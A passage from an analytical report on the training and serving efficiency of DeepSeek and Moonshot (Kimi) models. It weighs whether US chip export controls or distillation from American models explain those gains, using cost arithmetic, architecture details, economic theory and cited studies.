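Training takes about six operations per active weight per token: two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main run needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is one-thirtieth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek gives the cost as follows, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

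| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run (pre-training) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The main run used 2.664 million chip-hours, which would take 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s. That is 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip performed about 340 trillion operations per second. An H800, like an H100, peaks at about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek therefore got about 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak, or 34% of its 16-bit peak. Both percentages are inexact because the run mixed the two precisions, and slightly too low because the factor of six leaves out some of attention's arithmetic.

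V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed so little arithmetic, not because DeepSeek ran its chips close to their theoretical limit. At the same utilisation and price, the same run with all 671 billion weights active would have cost nearly $100 million. DeepSeek's engineering of the links and the 8-bit calculations kept the chips from performing much worse.

The $5.576 million covers much less than it cost to create V3. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of serving the model to users, and it is a hypothetical rental price, because DeepSeek ran the job on its own cluster. In post-training, DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the table does not list the cost of training that model. If V3's final run took a fifth or less of the whole programme's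 compute, as Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3, the programme's compute would have cost at least $28 million at the same rental rate. The published figure is a believable price for one training run and is comparable only with the prices of other single runs.

### Serving V3 to users

A model answers a request in two stages: prefilling, in which it reads the whole prompt at once, and decoding, in which it writes the answer token by token. Decoding depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. DeepSeek runs the two stages on separate groups of chips so that it can tune each stage on its own.

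*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek as using units of 32 H800s for processing prompts and units of 144 for generating answers. Each chip can process up to 9,213 prompt tokens per second. That figure includes 56.3% whose keys and values DeepSeek has already computed and saved, for example because a user has sent the same document again. Excluding these tokens, the rate is 4,026 per second. DeepSeek also monitors which experts are busiest and makes extra copies of them, updating the selection about every ten minutes.

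V3 can also produce more than one token at a time. During training, it learned to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one, which DeepSeek says improved its benchmark performance. A service can use the predicted second token as a guess and have the main model check it, which is faster than generating each token separately.

### Moonshot's optimiser

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, resembles V3. It has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and it uses DeepSeek's compressed attention. Its main novelty was the optimiser, the rule that turns the results of the backward pass into changes to the weights. V3 used the common choice, AdamW, which sets the size of the change separately for each weight. Moonshot used a modified form of Muon, which treats a whole matrix of weights together. Muon adjusts the proposed change until it is about equally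 strong in every direction, so that a few dominant patterns don't outweigh weaker ones that may also be useful.

With Muon, a model needs fewer tokens, and therefore less arithmetic, to reach a given level of performance. At large scale, however, attention scores can grow so large that training becomes unstable. Moonshot's version, MuonClip, scales down the weights that produce the scores when the scores get too large. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. Such jumps can waste computing time, because a developer may have to go back to a saved copy and repeat part of the run.

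By the formula used for V3, K2's main training run took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations, 9% fewer than V3's. The two models differ in many ways besides Muon, so this comparison doesn't show how much Muon contributed. Moonshot said it wanted its models to learn more from each token because good training text is running short, which is a problem for developers everywhere.

Moonshot also gave K2 64 attention heads, half of V3's 128. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's report, says that at a length of 128,000 tokens, doubling the heads would increase inference computation by 83% but reduce the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Moonshot wanted K2 to work through long tasks step by step, and decided that the small gain in quality wasn't worth the extra computation.

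### Long texts and DeepSeek-V4

Even with a compressed cache, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. In 2025 DeepSeek introduced sparse attention, which it used in V3.2. A small component that needs little computation scores the earlier tokens, and the full attention mechanism then processes only those with the highest scores.

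DeepSeek-V4, which the company released as a preview in 2026, combines this with compression along the length of the text. The series has two models: Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active, and Flash, with 284 billion weights, 13 billion of them active. Some layers merge the cache entries of every few tokens into one, then use only the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge much longer stretches and use all the merged entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

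DeepSeek estimates that for a text of a million tokens, Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 did and 10% of the cache. Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the cache. V4's cache is about 2% of the size it would be with the common configuration of eight groups of heads. These savings apply at the longest length the models accept. In short texts, most of the arithmetic comes from the active weights rather than from attention. Pro has about a third more active weights than V3, so a short answer from Pro probably takes more arithmetic than one from V3.

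V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about three times V3's total. V4 Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter less than V3, yet DeepSeek reports that before post-training it outperforms V3.2 at the same stage on most benchmarks. DeepSeek ran these evaluations itself, but comparing performance as well as compute gives better evidence of improving training efficiency than a dollar figure does.

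Several smaller changes save memory and bandwidth. V4 stores the weights of its experts as 4-bit numbers, which take half the space of 8-bit ones. This does not speed up the arithmetic on existing chips, though DeepSeek calculates that future chips could be a third more efficient with it. DeepSeek also adopted the Muon optimizer for most of the model and halved the traffic needed to combine weight updates for the experts by sending them as 16-bit numbers. It widened the connections between V4's layers to make the model more capable, but this lengthens a training step by 6.7%.

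DeepSeek also now overlaps communication and calculation more finely by handling experts in small waves. A chip can calculate for one wave while it receives the next wave's tokens and sends the previous wave's results. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses matter most. DeepSeek tested the method on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's.

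### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from July 2026, is larger still. According to Moonshot's model card, it has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and its router picks 16 of 896 experts. That is 1.8% of the experts, compared with 3.1% in V3. But K3 uses 3.7% of all its weights for each token, slightly more than K2's 3.2%, because every token also passes through attention and the shared experts. K3 does nearly three times as much arithmetic per token as V3, not counting attention's additional work on long texts.

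K3's largest saving is in the cache. Moonshot replaced ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of the model's 93 layers. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that each head in these layers updates a single 128-by-128 matrix of numbers as it reads, instead of storing something for every token. With 96 heads, such a layer holds about 1.6 million numbers however long the text is. A layer that stored 576 numbers per token, as V3's do, would hold 576 million after a million tokens. A fixed-size summary of a long text must lose some detail, and the other 24 layers use a form of DeepSeek's compressed attention, which keeps an entry for every token. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that this mixture cut memory use by up to 75% in an earlier Moonshot model and produced text up to six times as fast.

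Another change, Attention Residuals, is meant to help the model learn better for the same compute by letting each layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all together. In K3's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot credits these two changes, along with sparser experts and better training and data recipes, with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. If that ratio holds at K2's size, the new recipe could match K2 with about 1.2 × 10^24 training operations. The ratio is Moonshot's own figure and covers all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the new architecture contributed.

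To save memory, Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the start of post-training. The weights take up roughly 1.5 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. The model still needs many chips, and Moonshot recommends serving it on linked groups of 64 or more. Kimi (2026) reports in the launch announcement that more than 90% of the input to its coding service is text it has already processed. It charges $0.30 per million tokens for such text and $3 for new text, so input costs an average of $0.57 per million tokens at a 90% rate. The tenfold discount suggests that reusing earlier work saves Moonshot a lot of money, although prices don't directly show its costs.

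Some of the efficiency work is now automated. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which means speeding up the small programs that run on the chips by rewriting them.

### Which methods answer the H800's limits

The H800 differs from the H100 only in having slower NVLink and weaker 64-bit arithmetic. The weaker arithmetic didn't affect V3's training, which used numbers of 32 bits or fewer. Therefore, only methods that reduce the need for NVLink can be responses to the restrictions specific to the H800.

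| Method | What it mainly saves | Specific to the H800? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | No |
| At most four machines per token | Bandwidth between machines | Hardly |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory at inference | No |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic and memory | No |
| No tensor parallelism in training | NVLink bandwidth | Yes |
| DualPipe | Time lost waiting for data | Partly |
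| Muon | Training tokens | No |
| Sparse and compressed attention | Arithmetic and memory on long texts | No |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Memory and arithmetic on long texts | No |

The four-machine limit reduces traffic over InfiniBand, which DeepSeek had at full speed, so it does not seem to be an adaptation to slow links. On H100s, NVLink is more than twice as fast and InfiniBand is no faster, so the gap between the two is wider and the reason for the limit is at least as strong. DeepSeek dropped the limit in V4 after redesigning how it divides the work between chips.

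DualPipe is only partly a response to the H800's limits. DeepSeek lists it among its adaptations to the chip, but the traffic it hides is mostly between machines, and anyone who spreads experts over many machines has that problem. The 8-bit workaround addresses a limit that the H800 shares with the H100, since DeepSeek attributes the 14-bit totals to Nvidia's whole Hopper generation.

The cut to NVLink was still a handicap. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second if communication is to overlap fully with calculation and add no time. A chip with the H800's peak 8-bit speed would therefore need about 325 gigabytes per second. This is about twice what NVLink delivers on an H800, and slightly less than it would deliver on an H100 if practical speed rises in line with peak speed. The actual need is lower because chips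 run well below their peak speed in real training.

Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model from November 2024, on a chip with a different weakness. Nvidia's H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory to the standard H100's 80, but it does arithmetic much more slowly. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined the code that Tencent published and found 16-bit training in a number format from Google, Microsoft's DeepSpeed library for dividing a model between chips, and an Nvidia feature that lets chips read each other's memory directly. All three were ordinary tools that American developers also used.

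Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can overcome limits on hardware. But they put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, while ChinaTalk, converting from peak 8-bit speed, puts it at only 15%. By ChinaTalk's figure, Tencent needed six or seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, and its software did not change that ratio.

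## Whether chip limits caused the efficiency gains

The chip controls probably pushed Chinese developers to do some specific engineering, mainly to get good performance from chips with slow links between them and, later, from Huawei's chips. There is much less evidence that the controls caused the larger savings. Developers with plenty of chips used many of the same methods, and models everywhere were getting cheaper to train, possibly at a similar pace.

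### Induced innovation

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks proposed that when an input to production becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Higher wages, for example, should encourage people to invent labour-saving machines. In the claim that chip limits made Chinese AI more efficient, the expensive input is compute. Brookings called the new training methods a direct result of the controls.

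Hicks's idea doesn't account for how much of the input a company uses. A method that cuts compute by 10% saves $500,000 on a $5 million training run and $100 million on a $1 billion run, so a company with many chips may have more to gain from efficiency than a company with few. Daron Acemoglu's 2002 theory of directed technical change combines the two incentives. Scarcity encourages companies to save chips by making each one more valuable, but it also reduces the number of chips they can use a more efficient method on.

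Which incentive wins depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Let C be compute and L the labour of researchers, and let A_C and A_L be the technologies that make each of them more productive. In the simplest version of Acemoglu's model, the long-run result is

A_C / A_L ∝ (C / L)^(σ − 1),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute directs innovation towards saving compute, as Hicks expected. If σ is above 1, the shortage directs innovation away from compute and towards making researchers more productive. Economists have no settled estimate of σ for AI development.

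Even where the shortage leads developers to save compute, the savings don't make up for the compute they lose. Multiplying both sides by C/L shows that effective compute (compute times its technology, relative to labour) is proportional to (C/L)^σ. If σ is 0.5 and a developer's compute falls to a quarter, its compute-saving technology becomes twice as good in relative terms, but its effective compute still falls by half. The theory can therefore support the claim that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, but not Brookings's stronger suggestion that the controls may have accelerated China's progress.

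A well-documented case of induced innovation comes from the American Civil War, which cut off most of Britain's supply of cotton from the Southern states and forced British mills to use lower-quality Indian cotton. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, found that inventors responded by developing technologies that made Indian cotton more productive. They focused on the inferior substitute, which had become abundant relative to American cotton. In a 2013 draft, Hanlon called the study the first empirical test of Acemoglu's predictions. The equivalent in AI would be methods for getting more out of the H800, the H20 and Huawei's Ascend chips, rather than methods that save compute on any chip.

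If scarcity caused the efficiency gains, Chinese developers should have improved efficiency faster after chips became scarce than before, and faster than developers who had plenty of chips. Their gains should also have been largest in the use of whatever the controls restricted, which was the speed of links between chips from October 2022 and computing speed as well from October 2023. The claim is doubtful if unrestricted developers made the same gains at the same time, or if Chinese models became more efficient no faster than models were already improving.

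### Forks and papers after the controls

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tried to measure how Chinese developers and researchers responded to American policy. Their first measure comes from GitHub, the main website for sharing code. A fork is a copy of a project (a repository) that a developer makes in their own account, usually to modify it. Jin and colleagues counted weekly forks for five weeks on either side of four events:

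- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking;
- the first country-wide chip controls, on 7 October 2022;
- the tighter controls of 17 October 2023;
- the further revision of 2 December 2024.

They used a triple difference, which subtracts rival explanations one at a time. Each term below is the change in forks per repository since the week before the event:

(China, LLM − US, LLM) − (China, other − US, other).

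"LLM" repositories are those on a list of generative-AI projects, and "other" repositories are the rest. Comparing China with the United States removes the effect of anything that raised interest in language models equally in both countries. Subtracting the same comparison for other software removes the effect of anything that made Chinese developers more active in general.

Across the four events combined, forks of LLM repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the Chinese series and by 0.012 in the American one. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per repository every eight weeks. Jin and colleagues report that the gap was widest around the controls that directly restricted access to compute. But the 0.131 figure doesn't subtract the change for other software. The full triple difference, which does, appears only as a graph.

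That omission matters because the week before the October 2022 controls overlapped with China's National Day holiday, when many Chinese developers were presumably away from their computers. The number of forks would have risen when they came back, even without the controls.

Jin and colleagues also inferred each developer's country from the time of day, assigning forks to China up to hour 17 and to the United States after that. If the hours are in universal time, which GitHub uses for its event records, the Chinese period runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing and also covers the European working day and the morning in New York. Because the Chinese series covers 18 hours and the American series six, a worldwide surge of interest spread evenly over the day would add three times as many forks to the Chinese series. The actual ratio was about twelve, so the split of hours alone probably doesn't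 explain the result, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

With only four events, coincidences can also affect the result. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, inside the five-week window after the last event. A popular Chinese model would raise forking of LLM repositories during Chinese hours even if the controls had not changed, and subtracting the trend for other software would not remove that effect. The windows for August and October 2022 overlap by more than a week. Jin and colleagues adjusted their margins of error for differences between repositories, but this doesn't account for other news in the same weeks.

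Even a perfect version of this measure would reveal little about efficiency. A developer who forks the code for Meta's Llama to build a chatbot has made no decision about how to train a model. Forks are better evidence of interest in open models than of efforts to save compute.

For the second, more relevant measure, Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers posted on arXiv, a site where researchers share their work, from 2022 to the end of 2025. They looked for terms in six areas: compression, efficient fine-tuning, efficient inference, efficient training, memory, and running models on small devices. For each area and quarter, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count, then subtracted the same difference for the third quarter of 2022, the last before the controls. (One caption gives the baseline as 2020, but the data begin in 2022.) They report that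 China's relative emphasis on these areas increased after the controls.

The number of efficiency papers cannot show whether researchers shifted their focus toward efficiency, because it rises with total output. Suppose that Chinese and American researchers each start with 1,000 AI papers a quarter, of which 100 are about efficiency. If China's output grows to 3,000 and America's to 2,000, and efficiency papers remain 10% of each, China's lead in efficiency papers goes from zero to 100. Jin and colleagues report that China's AI research output grew sharply relative to America's. They also count each author separately, so larger Chinese teams would raise China's count too.

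The share of each country's AI papers that deal with efficiency would be a better measure. A longer period before the controls would also help, since three quarters are too few to establish a trend. Some of the search terms, such as those for microcontrollers and mobile phones, have little to do with a shortage of data-centre chips. Jin and colleagues fairly describe their results as consistent with a response to the controls, but the results are also consistent with a growing Chinese AI industry that would have published these papers anyway.

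### How fast training gets cheaper anyway

Developers in every country need less compute each year to train a model of a given capability. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. It began well before the controls. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, recalls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that his team at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that this progress cut the necessary compute by a factor of about 1.68 a year. In January 2025, he guessed that the factor had risen to about 4.

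*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models' scores from many tests on a single scale and related them to training compute and release date. In its central estimate, capability rises by 0.297 units a year if compute stays the same, and by 0.168 units each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The table compares this with a range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes from a 2024 study, and with estimates from two Epoch AI publications, *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, from early 2025, and a later review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

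| Source | Yearly reduction in compute for the same capability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None given | 2 to 6 times |
| Epoch AI, initial training only | About 3 times | None given |
| Amodei | About 4 times | None given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Epoch AI, including post-training | About 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

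The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and because tests go out of date too quickly to track progress for long. Estimates also commonly assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Epoch AI reports an objection that this assumption alone could make one of its estimates up to nine times too high. Epoch also makes a simpler comparison between two American models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on a standard test of knowledge. This implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year at a company that was not subject to the controls.

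A few inventions account for most of the measured progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Google researchers invented the Transformer, and Google's sister company DeepMind worked out the balance. Neither company was short of chips. These estimates are extrapolated from experiments that used at most 10^18 operations to training runs of about 10^23. They also leave out gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for the bulk of recent progress.

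### DeepSeek-V3 against the trend

Amodei used the trend to argue that V3 was nothing unusual. He compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. At a factor of 4 a year, he expected an equally good model to cost a third to a quarter as much by January 2025. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute, so on the trend alone V3 should have cost as little as about an eighth as much as Sonnet. V3's published cost was $5.6 million, so if Sonnet cost less than about $45 million, V3 was more expensive than the trend implied.

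Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because Amodei did not disclose what Sonnet cost, and the factor of two is his own judgement. He also competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for export controls. But others reached similar conclusions. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* points out that many people compared V3 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, and that it was unsurprising for a model to match it with less compute later that year.

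V3 was well ahead of the usual efficiency trend when compared with Meta's Llama 3.1. In Epoch AI's comparison, V3 performed as well or better with about a tenth of the compute, and Meta had released Llama 3.1 only five months earlier, in July 2024. Epoch argued that this gain was not highly unusual, given a trend in which the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, however, five months of progress should cut compute by a factor of only 1.6, and even at 10 times a year the factor is 2.6.

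However, Llama was probably a poor representative of the best American models, as it did not use mixture of experts. Before V3's release, Liang Wenfeng said in an interview, which MR Online published in translation, that Llama's training efficiency was about two generations behind the best in the world. Llama may even support the scarcity argument, since Meta had many chips and built an inefficient model. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had many chips, and if Amodei's figures are right, at least one of them was about as efficient as DeepSeek after accounting for the trend.

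The trend is also so uncertain that a wide range of results would count as "on trend." If compute requirements fall by 2 to 50 times a year, ten months of ordinary progress could reduce them by anything from 1.8 to 26 times. The comparison shows that V3's low cost doesn't require a special explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the controls contributed something.

Training chips became harder for Chinese companies to buy after October 2023, so if scarcity drives efficiency, progress should have sped up since then. Moonshot estimates that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. That gain is slightly below the lowest central estimate in the table, so it doesn't look like an acceleration, although Moonshot may have measured efficiency differently from the researchers.

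### Comparing developers

If scarcity makes developers more efficient, comparisons between developers should also show it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimated how efficiently each of ten leading developers uses compute compared with small developers. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers, and Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. Microsoft's figure probably owes a lot to its Phi models, which it trained heavily on synthetic text generated by other models. The small developers presumably have the least compute, yet all ten leading developers were more efficient. Lack of compute evidently isn't enough to make a developer efficient, although small developers also lack other things, such as experienced staff.

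The same study found weak evidence that developers who focus on smaller models use compute more efficiently. Developers whose models were ten times larger had a compute factor 6.6 points lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

In a 2024 interview translated by MR Online, Liang estimated that the best Chinese models needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker designs and training methods. He estimated that they also needed twice as much data, so they used four times the resources overall. By his account, then, scarcity had not made Chinese models more efficient than foreign ones about 21 months after the first controls. The estimate is rough, and new methods take time to develop, so it doesn't rule out a later effect. DeepSeek's stated aim was to close the efficiency gap, which any company that is behind would want to do even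 without chip limits.

American models were also getting cheaper. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and did better on almost all tests at about a tenth of the price. That means the price fell by a factor of more than 6 a year, though price reflects the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it. He says that every leading company regularly finds methods that save compute, mostly by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10.

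Part of the apparent difference in efficiency arises because outsiders hear more about Chinese companies' efficiency gains. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, while closed developers keep theirs secret. Companies also publicize different strengths. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* observes that AI companies commonly show off how much compute they have, and that it's unsurprising for Chinese companies under export controls to advertise how much they can do with less.

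Scarcity can change how people work even without export controls. Gupta and colleagues note that academic labs in the United States cannot compete with richer organisations for the best chips, so they use older ones and look for the most memory per dollar. These labs rely on the same kinds of optimisation that Tencent used for its Hunyuan-Large model. This supports Hicks's general idea, but it also means that a tight budget, which most Chinese startups had too, can have the same effect as an export ban.

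DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to be efficient. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* credits the company with starting a price war in China by charging very little for access to its models. A company that wants to undercut its rivals without losing money has to lower the cost of running its models, however many chips it can buy.

Amodei also argues that export controls were not the main factor behind DeepSeek's innovations, because DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies. He relies on reports that it had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. He guesses that this was a half to a third of what major American companies had, but warns that the reports might be wrong. This argument fails if DeepSeek had far fewer chips, and Liang's complaint that chip bans were DeepSeek's main problem also counts against it. Amodei's argument from the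 trend doesn't depend on how many chips DeepSeek had.

### Fewer experiments

A shortage of chips makes it harder to find more efficient methods, because developers test a method by training models with and without it. Epoch AI reports that most of the compute AI companies pay for goes to experiments rather than final training runs. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told Congress that hundreds of experiments came before the final run of DeepSeek's V3. A developer with a tenth of the compute can run a tenth as many experiments of the same size, or the same number at a tenth of the size.

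Small experiments can mislead because some methods work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, when both trained with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. A researcher who could run only the smaller test would have seen a useful improvement but underestimated its importance.

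The shortage limits research even more than it limits total compute, because companies have to serve their customers first. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin Junyang, the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American compute might exceed China's by a factor of 10 to 100, and that American companies put a huge amount of it into next-generation research. At Qwen, he said, meeting existing commitments took up most of the compute. Suppose an American company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research, while a Chinese company has 10 units and has 2 left for research after serving its users. The American company then has 10 times as much compute in total but 30 times as much for research.

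Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026) reports that people at Tencent and Z.ai hold similar views. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that, at the same conference, Lin gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Executives have an interest in blaming the controls for their companies' lag, but Lin's account fits the evidence that research takes a lot of compute.

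Epoch AI suggests that companies with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. A company with a far more expensive training run loses far more if an untested method fails, so it may stick to what it knows. But Epoch notes that modern language models, scaling laws (the rules that relate compute to performance) and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most compute. If there is any difference, Epoch expects companies with little compute to find new methods more slowly.

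DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, does not appear to have seen any benefit in having few chips. CSIS quotes a 2023 interview in which Liang said of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, "We always wanted to carry out larger-scale experiments", and that it had therefore always tried to deploy as much computing power as it could. He was still short of compute in 2026. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes leaked minutes in which Liang estimated that the largest models have about 800 billion active weights, roughly ten times as many as China's most advanced ones. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute. That funding came to 50 billion yuan, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. The Low Down describes the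 document as a purported transcript, and its authenticity remains uncertain. If it is genuine, a lack of money was part of what kept DeepSeek from training a model that large.

### What the controls plausibly explain

The strongest evidence that the controls had an effect is how DeepSeek dealt with the H800's slow links. It avoided tensor parallelism because of them, and designed DualPipe partly for the same reason. The timing fits, since the first round of controls mainly restricted link speed. But part of the gain from hiding communication only recovered speed that the controls had taken away, since a developer with H100s would have had less waiting to hide.

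Work on Huawei's Ascend chips fits the cotton example even better. According to the minutes that Yicai Global describes, DeepSeek is adapting its models to these chips and has developed its own programming language, Tile Language, to depend less on Nvidia's software. The change reportedly reduces performance by only 1% to 2%. Few developers would have bothered with this if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, although Beijing's pressure on companies to use Chinese chips is also a cause. This work makes an inferior chip more useful but doesn't necessarily reduce the compute a model needs.

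The controls are a weak explanation for the biggest savings. Mixture of experts, compressed attention, 8-bit training and Muon would also help a developer with H100s, and Mistral adopted mixture of experts even though France faced no export controls. Scarcity may have led DeepSeek and Moonshot to adopt such methods sooner or push them further. This is particularly plausible for inference, where both companies ran short of capacity, but nobody has yet separated the effect of scarcity from the effects of tight budgets, price competition and the general trend toward efficiency.

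## How much of the performance came from copying US models

Chinese developers have almost certainly improved their models by distilling American ones. The gain may match that from several times as much compute, but nobody has measured it on a Chinese flagship model. If an American company has already paid for the hardest part of the work, a cheap Chinese model is weaker evidence that chip scarcity makes developers more efficient.

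### What developers collect, and why it saves compute

Distillation began as a way to make large models cheaper to run. Google introduced the language model BERT in 2018, and a year later other developers distilled it into a smaller version, DistilBERT, according to Quanta Magazine. Google, OpenAI and Amazon now sell distillation as a service.

The simplest method is to send a strong model many questions, save its answers, and train another model to imitate them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four uses of the stronger model. It can write new examples, write out its reasoning step by step, or filter errors and duplicates out of existing data. These three uses supply data for pre-training and for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates good solutions. The stronger model can also grade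 the weaker one's answers during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, takes less compute than reinforcement learning. A model in reinforcement learning may use compute on many failed attempts before it solves a hard problem, while a model that imitates a finished solution skips those attempts. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation therefore offers a shortcut through the work that now takes up most of those companies' compute.

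The best public evidence of what distillation can do comes from DeepSeek's R1, which DeepSeek used to train several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Epoch AI compared their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active weights | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
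| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI puts the text needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. Training the largest of these Qwen models on that much text takes about

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is roughly one five-thousandth of the compute that Epoch estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. But this overstates the saving, because Alibaba had already put the Qwen models through their own pre-training. The scores also show that some abilities survive distillation better than others. The smallest model kept most of R1's score in maths but lost more than half of it in science.

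### Why distillation doesn't replace training

A developer that distils another company's model still has to pre-train its own, and the amount of computation this takes depends on the number of weights and tokens, not on where the text came from. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told VOA that blocking distillation would mostly affect post-training for interim releases, while losing access to rented chips would hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

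Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning either. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from inside the AI developer Zyphra, distilled data is mostly starting material for fine-tuning, and the major gains in capability come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI similarly expects that developers will need to run large-scale reinforcement learning themselves if they want their models to reason well across many kinds of task.

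Epoch AI has only thin evidence on how much distillation helps with broad capability, as opposed to a score on one test. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation cuts the compute needed to get close to the frontier several times over, but does not make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

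### The accusations and the denials

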